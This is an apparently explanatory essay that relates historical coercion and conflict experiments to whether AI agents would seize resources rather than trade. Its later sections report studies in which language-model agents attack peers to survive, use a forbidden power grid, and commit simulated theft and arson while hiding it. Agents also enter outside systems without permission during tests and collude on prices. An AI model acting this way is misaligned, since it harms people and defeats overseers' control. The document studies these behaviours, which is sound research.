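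Dell used the boundary of the mita region to measure the mita's effects two centuries after it ended. Communities just inside the boundary had to send workers, while those just outside didn't. Dell studied a stretch in southern Peru where elevation and ethnic make-up are similar on both sides, because parts of the boundary follow a steep mountain edge, where a simple comparison would be misleading. Tax and population records from just before 1573 also show no difference between the two sides of this stretch.

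Household consumption today is about 25 per cent lower on the mita side, and the share of children with stunted growth is about 6 percentage points higher. The stunting result is firmer because it comes from a height census of schoolchildren that covers about four times as many districts as the household survey.

Dell traces the difference partly to land ownership. The government didn't want to compete with private landowners for workers, so it discouraged large estates in mita districts and promoted communal land. After the mita ended, Peru abolished communal ownership without giving peasants enforceable titles, and the peasants lost much of their land to confiscation. Outside the mita districts, large landowners had secure property and enough political influence to get roads built. The mita districts still have poorer road connections and more subsistence farmers.

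The estates outside the region also had workers attached to them, so Dell's 25 per cent measures the difference between two coercive systems, rather than what people lost compared with freedom. Dell argues that the landowners, though they weren't trying to make everyone prosperous, protected their workers from a state that took more. These workers were better off because a powerful landowner had a stake in them, which is Olson's encompassing interest on a smaller scale.

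The state also had a stake in its subjects because it needed miners for generations, and it kept to an existing rule that limited labour drafts to one seventh of a community's men. Thompson expects this kind of restraint from a patient AI. The people survived as a source of labour, but their descendants were still poorer two hundred years after the drafts ended.

### Arming in the laboratory

Historical cases differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of one condition, but experimenters can set the conditions. In *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) ran 24 experiments with 279 people to test Hirshleifer's model of conflict, in which each side divides its resources between production and fighting over what both produce. Some subjects kept the same partner throughout, while others had a new partner each round.

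Durham and colleagues compared subjects' behaviour with two predictions. In the Nash solution, each side arms as much as is best for itself given what the other does. In the cooperative solution, both sides arm less and earn more in total. Subjects came much closer to the Nash solution, though they tended to arm somewhat less than it predicted. In the earlier example of two agents with 100 units each, the Nash solution wastes half of what they could produce, so behaviour like the subjects' would waste a little less than half.

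Subjects with a fixed partner moved further towards cooperation. Their choices were more cooperative in the sixteenth round than overall, and when one partner held back, the other tended to hold back too. Durham and colleagues interpret this as people learning to cooperate.

Experiments have also tested the paradox of power, in which the poorer side catches up by fighting harder. *The Paradox of Power* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 2008) reports that the richer side pulls further ahead only when conflict is decisive enough. The table illustrates this by extending the earlier example, in which one side starts with 140 units of effort and the other with 60, to contests where an advantage in arms is more decisive.

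| Decisiveness (m) | Richer side ends with | Poorer side ends with | Share of possible output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 per cent |
| 2 | 41 | 33 | 63 per cent |
| 4 | 46 | 19 | 68 per cent |

The richer side starts with 2.3 times as much as the poorer side. Its lead grows only in the last row, to about 2.5 times, and even then the richer side ends with a third of what it could have produced in peace.

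### Attempts to get out of the contest

Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues extended the same kind of game to see what people do after a conflict and when they meet again. Subjects put much less effort into taking when play was repeated, because some groups stopped fighting completely, often after a lot of fighting at the start. Players had to send a costly signal before they could reach peace.

Lacomba and colleagues also let losers destroy resources. Even without repeated play, this could reduce fighting and raise total output. If a winner expects the loser to burn half of a prize of 100, winning is worth only 50 and justifies less effort. African villagers who left their ivory uncollected also made robbery less profitable. In both cases, the weaker side needs some control over whether there is anything to take.

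How much damage the fighting does also matters. *The Costs of Conflict* compares two models, one in which war destroys the same amount however heavily armed the sides are, and one in which heavier arms do more damage. Peace is more likely in the second. In the paper's experiment, pairs of people repeatedly choose between splitting a resource and fighting for it. If the reasoning is right, a weapon that could take over a power station without damaging it would make peace harder to maintain than a bomb would.

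Another way to reduce theft is to give someone the authority to stop it. In *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, Duffy and Kim (2003) designed an experiment to test the theory that a government agent who chooses on everyone's behalf can make everyone in an anarchic economy better off. For illustration, suppose 70 of 100 people produce 10 units each and the other 30 rob them. If people change occupation until all earn the same, each ends with 7 units. If a government then makes every producer spend 1 unit on guards, and this reduces the number of robbers to 10, each person ends with 8.1, including those who used to steal. A single producer has too little reason to hire guards voluntarily, since one person's guards hardly affect how many others become robbers.

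The economist James Buchanan conjectured that people in a lawless society would unanimously agree to ban theft. In *An Experimental Investigation of Hobbesian Jungles*, Powell and Wilson (2008) created such a society in the laboratory to test his conjecture and measure the society's efficiency. Unanimity is hard to reach because a subject who is good at stealing may earn more without the ban. The stronger agent in the jungle would reject the ban for the same reason.

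People can also band together without a government. In *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict* (2012), subjects could use a commodity to earn money, plunder others or protect themselves. Allowing some of them to form groups and pool their resources did not increase cooperation and may have made conflict worse. A group that can defend its members can also rob outsiders more effectively. The result counts against the hope that people threatened by a stronger party will easily join together, though the groups in this experiment had no common enemy.

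### How far the comparison with AI holds

Nearly all the strong parties in these historical cases needed people to work for them. Caravans needed villagers to hunt elephants, British employers needed workers, and Spain needed miners in Peru. The exception is North America, where the strong party wanted farmland and increasingly took it by force instead of buying it. If AI systems come to do all useful work, the North American case will be a better guide than the others. Until then, the evidence from Britain and Peru suggests that an AI that needs human labour might use force to get it, especially when that labour is scarce.

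Human rulers also needed people to carry out coercion. The Spanish relied on local indigenous leaders to collect the conscripts and deliver them to the mines. Soldiers and officials can demand a share of the proceeds, refuse orders or change sides, which makes seizure less profitable. An AI that used machines to enforce its orders would avoid these problems, unless it had trouble controlling other AIs, as Gans predicts.

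The gaps in strength were also smaller than the one Yudkowsky and Thompson imagine. A large enough village could defeat a small caravan armed with guns, and men could flee the mita, though they lost their land and community. Subjects in the experiments differed in resources but hardly in intelligence. In the land example, a wider gap could mean fewer wars, because the weaker side would see that resistance was hopeless. Peaceful relations with a much stronger AI would therefore be little evidence that people were getting a fair price.

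Neither side could copy itself, either. A caravan that needed more fighters had to go back towards the coast to recruit them. When epidemics killed workers in Peru, Spain couldn't replace them, so it drafted the survivors and had reason to keep them alive. An AI that could make more workers and guards as fast as it could build computers and machines would face neither shortage. Copying could also weaken the lesson from repeated games. Laboratory subjects learned to cooperate because they would meet the same partner again, but an AI might be able to replace its human partner with a copy of itself.

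History may be too gloomy a guide in one respect, because people build AI systems and can test them before giving them power. Villagers had no say in what caravans wanted, and the Peruvian communities could not design the Spanish government. Whether building and testing AI systems helps depends on how well people can shape an AI's goals and on whether it behaves the same way after the tests.

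## How AI agents behave when they could take

The models of markets and the models of force both describe agents that know what they want and pick the best way to get it. Piccione and Rubinstein's robbers have preferences as consistent as those of Arrow and Debreu's consumers. Developers now build AI agents from language models, the systems behind chatbots, and let them shop, negotiate and write software, so researchers can check whether these agents fit the description. That check would not show whether the agents take things when they can, because an agent can have consistent preferences and still prefer to steal.

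### Do language models choose consistently?

Economists test consistency by looking for choices that contradict each other. Suppose an agent with 10 to spend buys 2 units of x and 4 of y when x costs 1 and y costs 2, then buys 4 of x and 2 of y when the prices are reversed. Each time, it could have bought the other bundle for 8. No fixed preferences can explain this if the agent always wants more. A common index gives these choices a score of 0.8, because the contradiction disappears if we pretend the agent had only 80 per cent of its budget. Completely consistent choices score 1.

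In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, budget problems about risk, time, sharing and food. Its choices averaged above 0.997 for consistency in each area, higher than people's in similar experiments, according to *Revealed Rationality* (2026). But each problem had only two goods, and a 2025 study by Wen found that telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made its choices much less consistent.

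In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to pick an investment from a short list that gave each option's expected return and risk. The models nearly always rejected an option with both a lower return and a higher risk than another, and they hardly ever ranked options in a circle (A over B, B over C and C over A). An agent with a circular ranking would be easy to exploit, because it would keep paying to swap one option for the next.

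Moving an option to a different place in the list could change how much a model valued it, and so could adding a third option that was clearly worse than the other two. These effects changed the model's choice only when it was nearly indifferent, but a seller could still use them to win close decisions without changing the product or the price.

All twelve models were risk-averse, some much more than others. Buchanan and Foster also used fine-tuning, a form of additional training, to give one model whatever risk tolerance they wanted. A developer could therefore influence how readily an AI would attempt a risky seizure. However, the models had to answer with a single letter, so the experiment doesn't show what they would choose after reasoning at length.

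Hadfield and Koh accept that language models often behave like textbook agents, but they don't think economists can simply relabel the consumers in their models as AIs. There is little evidence about what AI agents believe or how they update their beliefs, and findings about one generation of AI models may not hold for the next. Training can also have strange side effects. In one experiment, a model trained to write insecure code also suggested that a user having trouble with their spouse hire an assassin. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that results on consistency depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

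Market theory also assumes that agents take prices as given, and AI agents often don't. Hadfield and Koh describe simulations in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and cite similar evidence from German petrol stations. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) reports that language-model agents with competing profit goals have divided markets among themselves, and that curbing such collusion took strict enforcement. This is market power, not coercion, but it means the first welfare theorem no longer applies.

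*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that language models mostly didn't use their advantages in bargaining tests, whereas models of force assume that agents use whatever advantage they have. The language models tended to concede more when they had good alternatives or plenty of time, and less when they were in a weak position. In Houba and Luttens's model, the strong agent seizes goods just to get better terms later. More capable language models would have no reason to do that if they bargained like the ones tested, but this way of bargaining looks like a lack of skill that further training could fix.

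### An economy without theft

In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) studied whether agents would create economic relationships without being told to. They ran 24 small worlds with six agents each, using GPT and DeepSeek models. Every agent began with 38 units of energy and used 3 a day to stay alive, plus 0.08 for each model call. Three cybersecurity tasks a day gave 14, 22 and 34 units to agents that solved them. Agents could send messages, vote and give each other energy, but they couldn't take it from one another.

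In the 12 main worlds, agents made 86 transfers. Of these, 34 went to agents that couldn't pay the next day's charge, and 30 of those recipients survived the day. In a separate world with no work to do, agents exchanged messages and held elections but never transferred anything.

Agents also made loans, although no court could make anyone repay. Zhang and Shang counted 18 loans in the main worlds, but they counted a loan only if energy flowed back within a day, so the figure doesn't measure how often borrowers defaulted.

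The closest thing to power in these worlds was control over work. In half of the main worlds, an elected leader assigned the tasks. In the other half, agents held the same elections but the system assigned tasks at random. Leaders who controlled the work gave more of it to themselves, and inequality in work and energy was higher than in the random worlds. But there were fewer days when no one was assigned a task, and the longest any agent went without work was shorter.

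Some candidates promised work in return for votes. One won, gave the tasks to other agents, and later admitted breaking its promise. The voter had no way to enforce the deal, which is a small version of the problem with promises by rulers. Hadfield and Koh mention a theory in which programs that can read each other's source code cooperate even if they meet only once. That theory would be hard to apply to language models, because people still understand little of how these models work.

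The results depended more on the rules of the worlds than on the wording of the agents' instructions. Removing the instruction to survive made little difference to how often agents rescued each other. In four other worlds, Zhang and Shang let agents live on after they ran out of energy. There was 1 transfer in these worlds, compared with 41 in matching worlds. But agents still competed for control, with promises of work in return for votes rising from 9 to 36.

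Most agents in the main worlds were poor because they solved too few tasks. They earned 944 units in total, but staying alive and calling the model cost them roughly four times as much. Dividing the work more fairly wouldn't have closed that gap.

### Two agents and no food

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, let agents take energy from each other. The agents moved around a grid looking for energy, losing 2 units for each move and 1 for staying put, and died when they ran out. An agent could share energy with a neighbour or kill it and take what it had. Agents had no action for trading, and because energy was the only good, they had little to trade except energy now for energy later.

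In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. The prompt described the rules, including the option to kill, but gave the agents no goal. Some trials added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared when told it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
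| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Masumori and Ikegami's text describes the opposite pattern from their table, which these figures follow.)

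Five of the eight models never attacked, although a selfish agent that wanted to live longer should have attacked here. The victim could never produce anything, so Olson's reason for sparing it didn't apply, and nobody was left to punish the attacker. With more food and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o attacked only occasionally and shared often, so scarcity seems to have made it more violent.

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's attacks may reflect a genuine survival instinct, because it attacked less when told it was playing a game. That is a lot to infer from what were probably about six trials per model in each condition, since all the rates are multiples of one sixth. GPT-4o would then have attacked in five trials without the sentence about a game and in one with it, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time. The sentence may also have changed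 what kind of text the prompt called for.

In another of their tests, agents had to fetch treasure, and in some trials the only route crossed poisoned ground that would kill them. GPT-4o always went for the treasure when the route was safe, but when the route was poisoned it entered the poison only a third of the time. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro entered it every time. In the earlier formula, the threat of a large loss protects the victim, but it wouldn't deter an agent that follows instructions even when doing so destroys it, so people would have to deter whoever gave the instructions.

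### Taking what the rules forbid

That simulation did not prohibit killing. Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, added a prohibition and human victims. Four copies of a model had to last 13 turns, using one unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery, which held enough for everyone if they divided it equally. They could also take 10 units at a time from a power grid, but the prompt said the grid supplied hospitals and homes and that using it was forbidden.

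Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B almost never used the grid. Four copies of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B used it about 31 times per run when power was scarce. That gave them over 300 units of power, although four agents need only 52 to last the whole run. They used it about 20 times even when they started with all the power they needed. Scarcity significantly changed the behaviour of five of the eleven models, but it can't explain why the Qwen agents took this much.

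The agents rarely gave each other power. This differs from Zhang and Shang's worlds, perhaps because an agent here had to meet another agent at a particular table before giving it anything.

Instructions reduced forbidden actions, though not equally for every model. Adding moral and emotional guidance to the prompt cut Qwen's use of the grid from 31 times to 21 when power was scarce. Mohammadi and Yavari cut it to 7 by adding text about feeling guilty after the model had broken the rule. Both methods reduced Gemini 2.0 Flash's forbidden actions from 69 per cent of turns to about 16 per cent. In *Survival Games* (2025), where a robot, its owner and a third party run short of food, the robot's behaviour also depended on whether the prompt was cooperative or adversarial, but each result is an average of only three runs.

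In May 2026, the startup Emergence AI tested newer models for longer. Its *EMERGENCE WORLD* describes simulated towns that ran for about two weeks, each with ten agents that needed energy to survive. The agents had tools for theft, assault and arson, although Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports that the rules explicitly prohibited such acts. The table's results come from SAN's *Researchers put chatbots in a simulation*, except those for GPT-5-mini's crimes, which come from A1.ro's *Cum ar putea distruge AI o societate în doar 4 zile*, an article that relies on the Daily Mail.

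| Model running the town | Crimes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents survived |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All died within a week because they failed to earn energy |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | All died within four days |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crime was still rising when the test ended |

These figures come from one run per model, though Emergence AI says other runs followed the same general pattern. The company's chief executive, Satya Nitta, thinks the models' system instructions most likely caused the differences. If so, the crime figures reflect developers' choices as well as the situation the agents were in. In September, the company released a sequel. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that agents in the sequel again stole and also tried to hide what they were doing.

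Agents have also broken rules outside simulations. In 2026, several developers disclosed that their agents had entered outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without permission during tests. METR, which evaluates AI systems, judged in August that the agents in the Hugging Face case seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. The lack of permission clearly did not stop these agents, but this doesn't show that they weighed taking against buying, since the information they were looking for wasn't for sale.

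### When taking backfires

Grok's town fits the models in which fighting takes effort away from production. According to SAN, its agents spent all their time hurting each other instead of solving the problems that earned energy. But GPT-5-mini's agents committed almost no crime and still starved, so Grok's might have died even if they had been peaceful.

*Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) provides a more controlled test of whether agents benefit from taking. It simulates hunter-gatherers who can hunt, share food or rob each other. Robbery uses energy, and its chance of success depends on relative strength. The prompts specify how selfish agents should be, so the experiment shows how selfish agents fare, not whether models are selfish by default.

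Each run began with eight agents, two of each of four types. Selfish agents or their descendants survived to the end in 4 of 20 runs, compared with 12 for agents that cared about everyone and 10 for agents that helped only those who cooperated. When food was scarce, some selfish agents killed each other because they saw each other as rivals. These killings count slightly against thezvi's worry that AIs would respect each other's property while robbing people. But hunting worked much better in groups, so these agents needed each other more than self-sufficient AIs would.

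### What simulated theft can't show

The agents in these experiments can't overpower a government or replace the people they deal with, so they are much weaker than the agents Kulveit, Yudkowsky and Thompson discuss. An agent that behaves well now might do so because its developers trained it to, or because it has no prospect of winning. More capable models might also recognise a simulation and behave differently outside it. Most of the studies used models that developers have since replaced, and the results varied too much between models to support a forecast about AI in general.

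Simulated theft also has no real consequences, such as a victim losing a home or a thief going to prison, so an agent may treat stealing as one more move in a game. People in laboratory experiments at least win or lose money.

A better test would let agents choose between buying something and trying to seize it, and would vary the odds of success and the penalty for failure. Suppose a successful seizure is worth 100 to the agent, buying is worth 10, and a failed seizure brings a penalty of 50. By the earlier formula, an agent that weighs these payoffs should attempt a seizure only if its chance of success is above 40 per cent. If the penalty rose to 350, that threshold would rise to 80 per cent. An agent that ignored penalties would attempt a seizure at anything above 10 per cent in both cases, and one that strictly respected property would never attempt one. None of the experiments described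 here varied the odds and penalties in this way, so we can't tell from them which kind of agent developers are building.
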